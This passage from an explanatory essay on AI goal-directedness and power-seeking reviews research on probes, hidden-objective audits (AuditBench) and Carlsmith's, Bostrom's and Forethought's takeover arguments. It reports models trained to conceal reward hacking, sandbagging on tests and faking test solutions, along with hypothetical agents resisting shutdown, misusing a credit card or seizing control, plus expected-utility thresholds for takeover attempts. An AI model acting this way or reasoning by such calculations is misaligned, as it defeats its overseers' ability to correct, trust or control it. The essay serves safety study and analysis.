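- *Plan and execute*: do the same, but also build the towers move by move, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined*: measure the blocks, plan two equal towers and build them.

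To find R_able for the first task, the researchers asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each, they added errors from the model's record to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average true height of these towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when asked only to measure.

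Two models can build equally tall towers and get different scores. Suppose there are five blocks, and a random pair averages 15 cm while the best pair reaches about 17.5 cm. Both models build towers averaging 16.1 cm, which is 1.1 cm above the random average. If one model measured well enough in the simple test to reach 17.2 cm, or 2.2 cm above the random average, its score is 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5. If the other measured so badly that it could only reach 16.1 cm, its score is 1.1 / 1.1 = 1.

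Most of the real models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall on the tasks that required measuring could be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in measuring.

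The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model, not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, but still shorter than its measuring ability allowed.

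These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the method could still be used on them. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the method concerns only the goal in the prompt. If training has taught a model to finish quickly, it may be pursuing that aim very well when it stops measuring early. The method also assumes that models try at least as hard on the simple tests as on the larger tasks. A model that deliberately did badly on the simple tests would lower R_able and could get a high score with little effort.

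Correcting for ability helps with the first error but not the second. If the website agent uses all its skill to keep the site up, but only for the sake of its grade, it will still get the top score for aiming to keep the site up.

### An agent in a grid

One way to go further is to examine the system's internals as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does both for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid showing walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It chose one step at a time and was told to take as few steps as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from no inner walls to mazes.

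The researchers first hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking revisited places they had already been and headed for dead ends they had already seen. This wandering could have come from a lack of ability or a lack of aim, so the researchers decided to show the agent the whole grid.

When the agent could see the whole grid, 97.3% of its steps were on a shortest route in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The figure was 100% in grids without inner walls and 66.6% in mazes. We would expect these results from an agent that aims for the goal but has trouble with mazes.

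The researchers also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance over 300 pairs of grids. If the agent had relied on a habit such as heading right, its performance would have changed, just as a mouse that always goes left misses the cheese when we move it.

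The agent was worse at ignoring things it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

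The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may have a weak aim of its own to collect keys, like the agent that kept collecting keys after opening every chest. But it may instead have wrongly believed that it needed the key, because the instructions still described doors and told the agent to get the key before trying to open one. The 75% also somewhat overstates how strongly the key attracted the agent, since up to half of random moves in an open grid would bring it closer to any given square. A tester could add a sentence to the instructions saying that the grid has no doors. An agent that was merely mistaken should then leave the key alone.

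### Reading a map from the activations

The researchers used probes to find out what the agent believed about the grid. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from a model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives the example of a probe for truth, which receives the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true" and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false", but never the sentences themselves. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, researchers infer that the model represents whether a sentence is true.

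In the grid study, a probe received activations from just before the model began its reasoning, along with the coordinates of a square. It predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The maps were right for about 70% of squares overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. The probe rarely missed the goal but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was poor at finding walls. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from their true positions.

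Another probe predicted the agent's next moves. It got the next step right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. It also got the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases from the earlier activations, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers suggest that the model moves from representing where things are to representing what to do next.

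They then used the map to re-examine the agent's mistakes. If the agent believes the goal is further left than it is, a step to the left may be wrong in the real grid but sensible given that belief. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of aim.

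There are reasons to be cautious about this figure. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make some wrong moves look right. The map also makes many correct moves look wrong. In the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real grid, while 48.3% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. In the largest grids, both figures were about 60%. Across all sizes, about 87% of moves were right in the real grid and 82.5% were right on the map. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the map to predict its moves better than the real grid does. The researchers reply that their map puts the agent and the goal in one square each, while the model's own picture is blurred. They get a better fit when they allow several possible positions. Their explanation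 is reasonable, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right.

A more general problem is that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. The website agent's activations probably contain the day of the week, because every log entry has a date. A probe could find it there even if the agent repaired disks the same way every day. A powerful probe may also combine information in the activations to compute a fact that the model never computed. The researchers checked for this by trying larger probes for the agent's plans. These did no better overall, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the grids themselves.

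To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes. The grid study did this by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers took pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, and copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. When the correct move was the same in both grids, patching left the agent's move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure hadn't simply broken the model.

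Copying all the layers for the grid's squares is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so the change in the agent's moves doesn't show that it was using the map that the probe decoded. The model may spread this information over many layers, so that changing one of them has no effect, or it may choose its moves in some other way. The map is evidence about what the activations contain, but it hasn't yet been shown to cause the agent's moves.

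Other researchers are trying to connect the two kinds of evidence for aims as well as for beliefs. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes a target sub-goal and compares it with both the readouts from a model and the model's output after an intervention.

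### Why inner evidence needs behaviour

Even a successful intervention would not by itself show what kind of state the researchers had changed. Suppose changing one state in the website agent makes it stop repairing the site. That state might be the aim of keeping the site online, or the belief that the site is offline and needs work. To find out which, we would have to see how the agent uses that state in different situations, such as when someone else is already fixing the fault.

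*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes this argument mainly about beliefs. Researchers choose the labels that a probe learns, and the choice can greatly affect the result, as it did in work on the Othello network, where squares could be labelled as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Some early probes for truth learned from affirmative sentences and then failed on sentences containing "not", so they had picked up something other than truth. Later probes did better, but a probe for truth may still be tracking what most people believe instead.

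The main worry in the paper is that probes are too coarse to separate a belief from an *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. The website agent might act on a supplier's notice when installing a minor update, but check it first when a mistake could wipe out customers' orders. In that case, it would have accepted the notice without fully believing it. A probe might give the same reading both times. To tell the difference, we would have to vary what is at stake and watch what the agent does. The paper therefore proposes combining tools that look inside models with demanding tests of their behaviour in many settings.

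This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but probes can still help testers decide what to test. If a probe showed that the website agent tracked the status page during every repair, a tester would have a reason to make the checkout and status page fail together.

### What behaviour leaves open

If inner evidence depends on behaviour, we also need to know how much we can learn from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies whether we can predict what an idealised agent will do in a new environment. The agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always chooses the action that is best according to this model. It knows exactly what its actions lead to in the environment where we have watched it. The paper assumes that we know the agent's aim and have as much data on its behaviour as we like.

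One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose that all the patients start taking another drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that only 40% of them had before. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that the AI might have:

| | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
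|---|---|---|---|
| Before the other drug, both world models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the other drug, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the other drug, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both world models fit everything we have seen. They differ only in what they predict for the 60% of patients whom nobody has observed at the new blood pressure. The AI's choice depends on what it believes about those patients, and its past choices don't reveal those beliefs.

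Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. When the AI has no other information about the patient, we can rule out A if

P_B(z, works) > P_A(z, works) + 1 − P_A(z)

Here *z* is the new blood pressure. P_B(z, works) is the share of all patients who had that blood pressure before the change and for whom B worked. P_A(z, works) is the same share for A, and 1 − P_A(z) is the share who had a different blood pressure. The left side is the worst that B could do, if it failed for every patient we haven't observed at *z*. The right side is the best that A could do, if it worked for all of them. In the example, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and we could be sure that the AI wouldn't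 choose A.

We can predict more when the new situation was already common in the old environment, or when we have watched the agent in several environments. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour lets us rule out any action. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy for the aim we think it has. We can still say something about what the AI will do if we know that the proxy is closely related to that aim, though less than if the AI had the aim itself, but we can't rule out any action if we know nothing about how the two are related.

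Even if we knew the website agent's aim, we couldn't predict how it would respond to the take-down order without knowing whether it believed the order was genuine. A tester can get round this by giving the agent a realistic order in a simulation and observing its response. These limits on prediction matter most in situations that nobody can simulate safely or convincingly.

### Looking for an aim that someone has hidden

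It is hard to check whether a method finds a model's real aim when nobody knows that aim, so researchers can train a model to have a particular aim and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. In another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A score like that of Everitt and colleagues could also be misleading for such models.

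*AuditBench* repeats this kind of test on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to steer conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model. Another is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The models were also trained not to admit to their behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

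| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing many different openings on its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs, with a second AI model supplying a wide range of prompts. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Altering activations to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't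 have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

Chat alone rarely exposed the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when these models had to write messages as the user, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue by comparing how a model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

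In other cases the investigator had good evidence but didn't know how to use it. Some models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. One tool found signs of programming contests in these models' activations, a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and never checked whether the models were faking solutions. So the low success of tools that use activations may be partly due to the investigator's limited ability to use what they find.

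Hidden aims in ordinary models may also be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour trained narrowly into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops more gradually. Even among their own models, average success rates ranged from 51.3% to 22.2% depending on how each group was trained, and nobody knows which group an aim acquired in normal training would resemble.

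## When a known aim calls for control of the world

Suppose the operator learns from the tests that his website agent's final aim is to keep the site up. He still has to work out whether the agent will seek power. It needs some control of the servers, but it can repair faults without money of its own, a thousand spare computers or any say over what the operator's staff do. An agent with an aim about the world needs some control of the things that aim concerns, but this is usually far less than general power or power over people.

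A system can have a harmful aim without seeking power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. Its designers want both towns to have electricity, but in certain storms the system sends electricity only to town A, which may be very bad for town B. But the system doesn't hack into other computers to plan better routes, and it doesn't resist when people try to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that does these things. He also suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", because having more options helps a planner.

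### How much control an aim takes

Some aims concern only the system's own conduct. An agent that aims never to write anything false can succeed by controlling only its own words. An agent that aims to minimize falsehoods everywhere has a reason to block other people's posts, and might even tell one lie to prevent ten. Both aims produce truthful answers in ordinary conversation, so to tell them apart, a tester would have to give the agent a chance to stop someone else's lies by telling one of its own.

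An aim about conduct can still lead to an aim about outcomes. In a later essay, Carlsmith considers an AI that wants to act in ways an ideal judge would approve of. The judge is imaginary, so the approval isn't an event in the world. But if this judge would approve of ending malaria, the AI has an outcome to work toward, and power would help it achieve that outcome.

For aims about outcomes, it matters whether there is a point at which the system has enough. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines AI systems that value copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. Suppose a trillionth of the universe's resources is enough to make the maximum. A guaranteed trillionth then gives the AI everything it wants, and a 10% chance of the whole universe is worth only a tenth as much. If making the maximum would take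 the whole universe, the 10% chance is worth a hundred billion (0.1 × 10¹²) times as much as the guaranteed trillionth. An aim can also count directly against using resources, as in the example in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* of an AI that aims to use as few as possible.

Aims can similarly be limited in time. Carlsmith's example is a coding task with a ten-minute deadline. Hacking into extra computers might help, but there may not be time to do it. He thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are short enough for this to apply, though helping a company grow over five years is not. A long-term aim can also appear by accident, for example if a system takes "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future. Making an AI care only about the near future is harder than it sounds. Salamon points out that an AI that cares only about the next second's reward and measures time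 by a clock might tamper with the clock.

An aim about one place normally requires less control than a worldwide one. The website agent needs access to one company's servers, whereas an agent that aimed to keep every website up would need access to networks in every country. But a local target can have distant causes. An agent that aimed to keep one valley as cool as it was in 1990 would have to influence the global climate, so we need to ask where the causes are as well as where the target is.

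Many aims apply only while someone gives permission, and the details of that condition can give the agent a reason to influence the person. Suppose the website agent gets a value of 1 if the site is up with the operator's permission, and 0 otherwise. Once he orders the site down, the agent can get only 0, so it has a reason to prevent the order, perhaps by disconnecting his phone. We could remove this reason by also giving it 1 for taking the site down when he orders it. But then, if it has a 95% chance of keeping the site up and is certain to succeed at taking it down, it does slightly better when he closes his shop and orders the site down, so it has a small reason to encourage him to close. A further rule, forbidding the agent to influence the operator's decision except by answering his questions honestly, would deal with both problems.

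Conditions like these can allow some kinds of power and exclude others. Carlsmith notes that an AI that runs a company has to be averse to the kinds of power-seeking that nobody intended, but it can't be averse to all power-seeking, since the work involves acquiring resources.

Even the aim that may seem the safest, that people keep control over AI, can call for power if it is an aim about outcomes. An agent that wanted people everywhere to keep control of every AI system forever would have a reason to monitor every AI company and stop any that became careless, which would take a great deal of power over people. If the agent aimed only to keep its own off switch working this week, it would need little more than access to the switch. If it aimed never to reduce anyone's ability to correct it, it would need no power, because it could meet that aim by refraining from certain actions.

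Most systems probably have several aims at once, and each can either restrain power-seeking or encourage it. A website agent that also aims never to deceive anyone has fewer routes to power. But a single unlimited aim among many limited ones still gives a system some use for more resources. This is part of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes a hypothetical superintelligence with a hundred, or ten million, strange preferences. Some of these can never be fully satisfied, so the system would want as much of the universe as it could get.

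We can't conclude from this alone that the system will seek power. Carlsmith warns against inferring power-seeking from one part of an AI's motivation, because the rest of its motivation and its circumstances also matter. Most people could use a billion dollars. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. Their aims are the same in both cases, but picking up the cheque takes far less effort.

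### The value of being certain

Even an AI with a limited aim seems to have a reason to seek power, because power can make success more certain. Carlsmith recounts Nick Bostrom's version of this objection, in which an AI tasked with making a single paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure that it has made one. *If Anyone Builds It* argues more generally that a superintelligence would prefer surer plans whatever its goals, and therefore plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

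The website agent has the same kind of reason. If it does its ordinary work, the site may have a 95% chance of staying up this week. A power cut or the operator could still bring it down. Complete control of the electricity grid, the telephone network and the operator would remove most of the remaining risk.

But an attempt to gain that control might fail, and then the agent would probably lose the access it already had. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *N* the value of not trying and *C* the value of having control. If failure is worth 0, the attempt has an expected utility of p × C, so it pays only if

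p > N / C

For the aim "keep this site up this week", not trying for control is worth *N* = 0.95 and having control is worth *C* = 1. For "keep as many sites up as possible forever", suppose *N* is 1 and *C* is 1,000.

| Aim | Not trying (N) | Having control (C) | An attempt pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this site up this week | 0.95 | 1 | 95% |
| Keep as many sites up as possible for ever | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

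Suppose each agent has an even chance of gaining control if it tries. Trying would lower the expected utility of the agent with the limited aim from 0.95 to 0.5 and raise the other agent's from 1 to 500. Bostrom's example shows that certainty has some value for a limited aim, but here it can add at most 0.05, and the agent would have to risk 0.95 to get it.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes this kind of comparison between cooperation and conflict. He suggests that if nobody can make reliably safe AI, systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy might still reduce the risk. Salamon's talk describes a case that favors conflict. An AI has an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape, and is certain to get a small reward if it cooperates. It will try to escape unless the reward is worth at least 80% as much to it as the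 universe.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The agent chooses whichever option has the higher expected utility.
- It estimates its chance of success fairly accurately.
- It has only one attempt to consider.
- The attempt itself costs nothing.
- Failure is worth 0.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly assumes that an AI trying to take over the world does so rationally and sees a realistic chance of success. Some systems could easily not fit this description, such as Taylor's models that are good at hacking and bad at judging larger plans. The threshold is little help in predicting what those models would do.

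The assumption about failure matters most for small bids for power. Suppose the agent could use the company's credit card, without asking, to rent a spare server. If the payment goes through, the chance that the site stays up rises from 95% to 99%. If the bank refuses it, the chance falls only to 94%, because the agent loses a little time. With *F* for the value of failure, the condition becomes

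p > (N − F) / (C − F)

This gives (0.95 − 0.94) / (0.99 − 0.94), or 20%. An agent that would never risk the site on an attempt to control the electricity grid could therefore still have a good reason to misuse a credit card. The reply to Bostrom's example is much weaker against small attempts that risk little than against large, risky ones.

The reply would also fail if the chance of success were high enough. If the website agent had a 99% chance of gaining complete control within the week, the attempt would be worthwhile even for its limited aim.

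A rule against the attempt works differently from a low chance of success. One kind of rule adds a penalty. If breaking it lowers the utility of the agent with the unlimited aim by 10 units, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt rises from 0.1% to (1 + 10) / 1,000, or 1.1%. The agent would still make the attempt if its chance of success were higher than that. A firm rule removes the option before the agent compares expected utilities, so the agent doesn't make the attempt, whatever its chance of success.

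### When each extra amount is worth less

An aim with no fixed limit can still make a gamble on world control unattractive if more resources are worth less and less to the system. People often value resources this way. Salamon cites Richard Posner's question of whether people would prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most people apparently choose the happy life.

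In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that AIs with very different aims should, with a narrow class of exceptions, be reluctant to gamble with resources. A cautious AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a conflict. Salamon suggests this caution might extend even to an AI that could use far more resources than the universe contains. Most of the expected value for such an AI might come from a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and controlling twice as much of the universe wouldn't necessarily make those experiments twice as likely to succeed. This argument is too speculative to offer much reassurance, but it shows that an unlimited aim doesn't always make an AI willing to gamble.

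Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train this kind of caution into AI systems on purpose and then pay them to cooperate. The systems might still have the wrong aims, such as making paperclips, but they could pursue them with their pay. The proposal uses this utility function, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 has a utility of about 0.63, while all the money in the world has a utility of just under 1. An AI with this utility function would take a guaranteed $39 over a 50% chance of $100, but would turn down a guaranteed $37 for the same chance.

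Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over, which would be worth nearly 0.5 to it. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the *x* dollars they promised. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds for any *x* above about $393. Forethought calculates that if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would want nearly all of the universe for the same cooperation, since 0.5 / 0.51 is about 98%. Which system has the aim also affects the price. If each instance cares only about its own pay, every instance needs a wage, but if they care equally about one another's, it is enough to pay one of them.

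The deal fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in taking over than to be paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might think so, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. An AI that is too cautious would be less drawn to taking over but more drawn to small thefts that are likely to succeed. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With the utility function above, cooperating is worth about 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the AI cooperates. Replacing 0.01 in the formula with 0.1 makes the AI more cautious. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 and stealing about 0.63, so the AI steals.

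The objection about certainty applies here too, because a cautious AI would want to be safe from disaster, and control of the world might make it safe. Forethought answers that a cautious AI that wants paperclips, for example, would gain more from its first few than from going on to fill the universe with them. It should therefore prefer a wage it would probably receive, which would let it make a few paperclips even if things went badly, to a takeover that is less likely to succeed but would prevent disasters altogether. Forethought also considers whether such an AI would take over to make the long-term future less variable, and argues that slightly higher pay would outweigh that benefit.

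Caution still doesn't suit every aim. A cautious AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that greatly helped people if it also slightly increased the risk of a terrible future. Suppose the AI is paid for obeying, and expects to receive that pay and use it to soften a fraction *q* of such disasters. Obeying an instruction that multiplies the risk of disaster by *k* then multiplies the risk of an unsoftened disaster by k × (1 − q). The AI will therefore obey as long as *k* is below 1 / (1 − q), which is 2 when *q* is 50% and 10 when *q* is 90%. But if the risk was tiny to begin with, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by 1,000. Forethought warns that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate, and advises companies not to combine this caution with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare.

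Some evidence suggests that training can produce the caution itself. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had one in their instructions. The two Gemma models did about as well as the same models with the description in their prompts, while the two Qwen models improved much less in the main test. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained versions of the Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples of the original questions. The Gemma models didn't show this advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of caution.

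Most of these results come from asking a model what it would choose if it had a bank account, so they raise the same doubt as other stated preferences, though one test did require the models to act on their preference by using a tool. A larger uncertainty is whether a model that learned caution with small sums would stay cautious if it had a real opportunity to take over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates part of this by training Qwen3-8B on gambles with low stakes and testing it on gambles with astronomically high ones. Forethought reports that in its first experiments the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. The high stakes were still imaginary, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over the world.

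### What else power-seeking requires

The threshold assumes an agent that compares plans and acts on the better one. In his later essay, Carlsmith describes three groups of conditions that must hold before an AI "goes rogue", by which he means that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

| Group | What the AI needs | How the website agent might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It can make plans, its behaviour comes from planning, it carries its plans through, and it considers plans that involve going rogue | An instance makes a plan but never writes it in the notes |
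| Motivation | It cares about some outcome, over a long enough time to gain power and use it | It cares only about finishing the current repair |
| Incentives | Going rogue is better overall, by its own standards, than its best alternative | Its chance of success is 50% and it needs 95% |

An AI that is able to plan to seek power might never consider doing so. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons. The AI may be like an honest employee who has never thought of embezzling money and would reject the idea at once, or like a thief without a conscience who hasn't noticed that his elderly neighbour's flat would be easy to rob. In the second case, we would be relying on a very capable system to keep making a mistake. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith says training might produce systems that avoid such plans even when power would help them, but he suspects this would be delicate, because the system would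 have to understand the world well yet keep overlooking one useful kind of plan.

Carlsmith breaks the incentives down into four factors. *Satisfaction* is how good the AI's best non-rogue option is. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain, *inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing. He doesn't assume that the AI calculates expected utility, but if it does, we can fit his factors into the threshold. Satisfaction determines *N*, ambition determines *C*, and failure aversion lowers *F*. If *I* is the cost of the inhibition, and the AI pays it whether or not the attempt succeeds, going rogue is worthwhile if

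p > (N + I − F) / (C − F)

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose her ordinary life is worth 10 to her, a life on the run with the money is worth 14, and being caught is worth −20. Having to lie and steal subtracts 2 whether or not she succeeds. For the theft to be worthwhile, her chance of success would have to be above (10 + 2 + 20) / (14 + 20), or about 94%. If failure only meant that the hack didn't work and nobody noticed, failure might be worth 5, and the threshold would be (10 + 2 − 5) / (14 − 5), or about 78%. Her employer could raise the threshold by paying her more, and lower her chance of success by improving security, without having to make theft impossible or find an employee he could trust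 with anything.

According to Carlsmith, much of the classic argument about AI takeover assumes a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that breaks none of its rules. It would then have reason to take over if it even slightly preferred having the world to its best alternative. Bostrom's paperclip example is convincing under these conditions. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would be in this position if progress were extremely fast. He has doubts because other powerful AI systems would exist by then, and people could use them to guard against it.

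Rules of conduct may also fail in this case. A superintelligence with a rule against lying might mislead people in a way that didn't count as lying by its own definition. Carlsmith replies that if developers could choose an AI's rules, they could include broad ones, such as not doing anything that people wouldn't approve of, and not taking over. A broad rule leaves fewer gaps than a rule against one method. The difficulty is in choosing the rules, because a tester may be unable to create the situations in which breaking a rule would help the AI most.

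Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, because companies want systems that can carry out long, complicated tasks. He thinks the argument about incentives is much less clear. This seems right to me, since a good employee also plans ahead and cares about results, and whether she steals depends on what else she wants and on her opportunities.

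### Seeking power and being given it

An AI system can gain power by seeking it as a means to something else, by seeking it for its own sake, or by receiving it without seeking it. The threshold applies most directly to power as a means. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a simple example, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and nothing for touching the blocks and ramps in the room, but they learned to move the blocks and lock them in place as barricades. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the walls, the hiders learned to take the ramp first.

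A system that learns to seek power as a means might end up valuing it for its own sake. Carlsmith, citing Richard Ngo, says this could happen because gaining power went along with good performance in training. We could test for this in the hiders by removing the seekers. If the hiders kept locking ramps with nobody looking for them, controlling the ramps would have become more than a means of hiding. If an AI values power for its own sake, knowing that its other aims are limited doesn't tell us how much power it would seek. The two motives can also reinforce each other, as in a person who loves money for itself and invests it to get more.

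Power that a system receives without seeking it is not evidence about its aims. If its owners keep giving it more money, a trading program might come to control a large share of a market without representing the market as something it could control. Likewise, if the website agent does well, the furniture company may put it in charge of payments, then staff accounts, then the building's locks. Its aim may stay the same, but each new permission can raise its chance of stopping the operator from closing the site, if it ever tries. That chance might rise from 50% in the first month to 97% by the sixth, which is above the agent's threshold of 95%.

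## What can be predicted when the aim is unknown

The operator could compare the agent's chances with a 95% threshold because he knew its aim. If he hadn't known it, he might still have been able to predict something, since some things are useful for almost any aim. Agents that aim to keep the site up, get good grades or sell as many chairs as possible would all do better with working servers, and each would probably fail if someone deleted it.

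Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. In his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, added power.

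Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, recounts Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π. Even this AI could use unlimited resources and would have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. Bostrom concluded, with many hedges, that existential catastrophe may be the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. That conclusion requires predicting what agents will do without knowing what they want.

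### Counting the aims that favour more options

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach either B or C. We know only that the agent ranks the three outcomes without ties. A comes first in two of the six possible rankings, and B or C comes first in the other four. If all six are equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that the agent will choose the door that keeps two outcomes open. With 99 outcomes behind that door instead of two, the chance would be 99%.

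We can reach a similar result without listing the rankings. If we swap A and B in any ranking that puts A first, the new ranking puts B first and so favours the open door. Each ranking that favours A gives a different new ranking, so at least as many rankings favour the open door as favour A. The rankings that put C first also favour the open door, so it has more in total.

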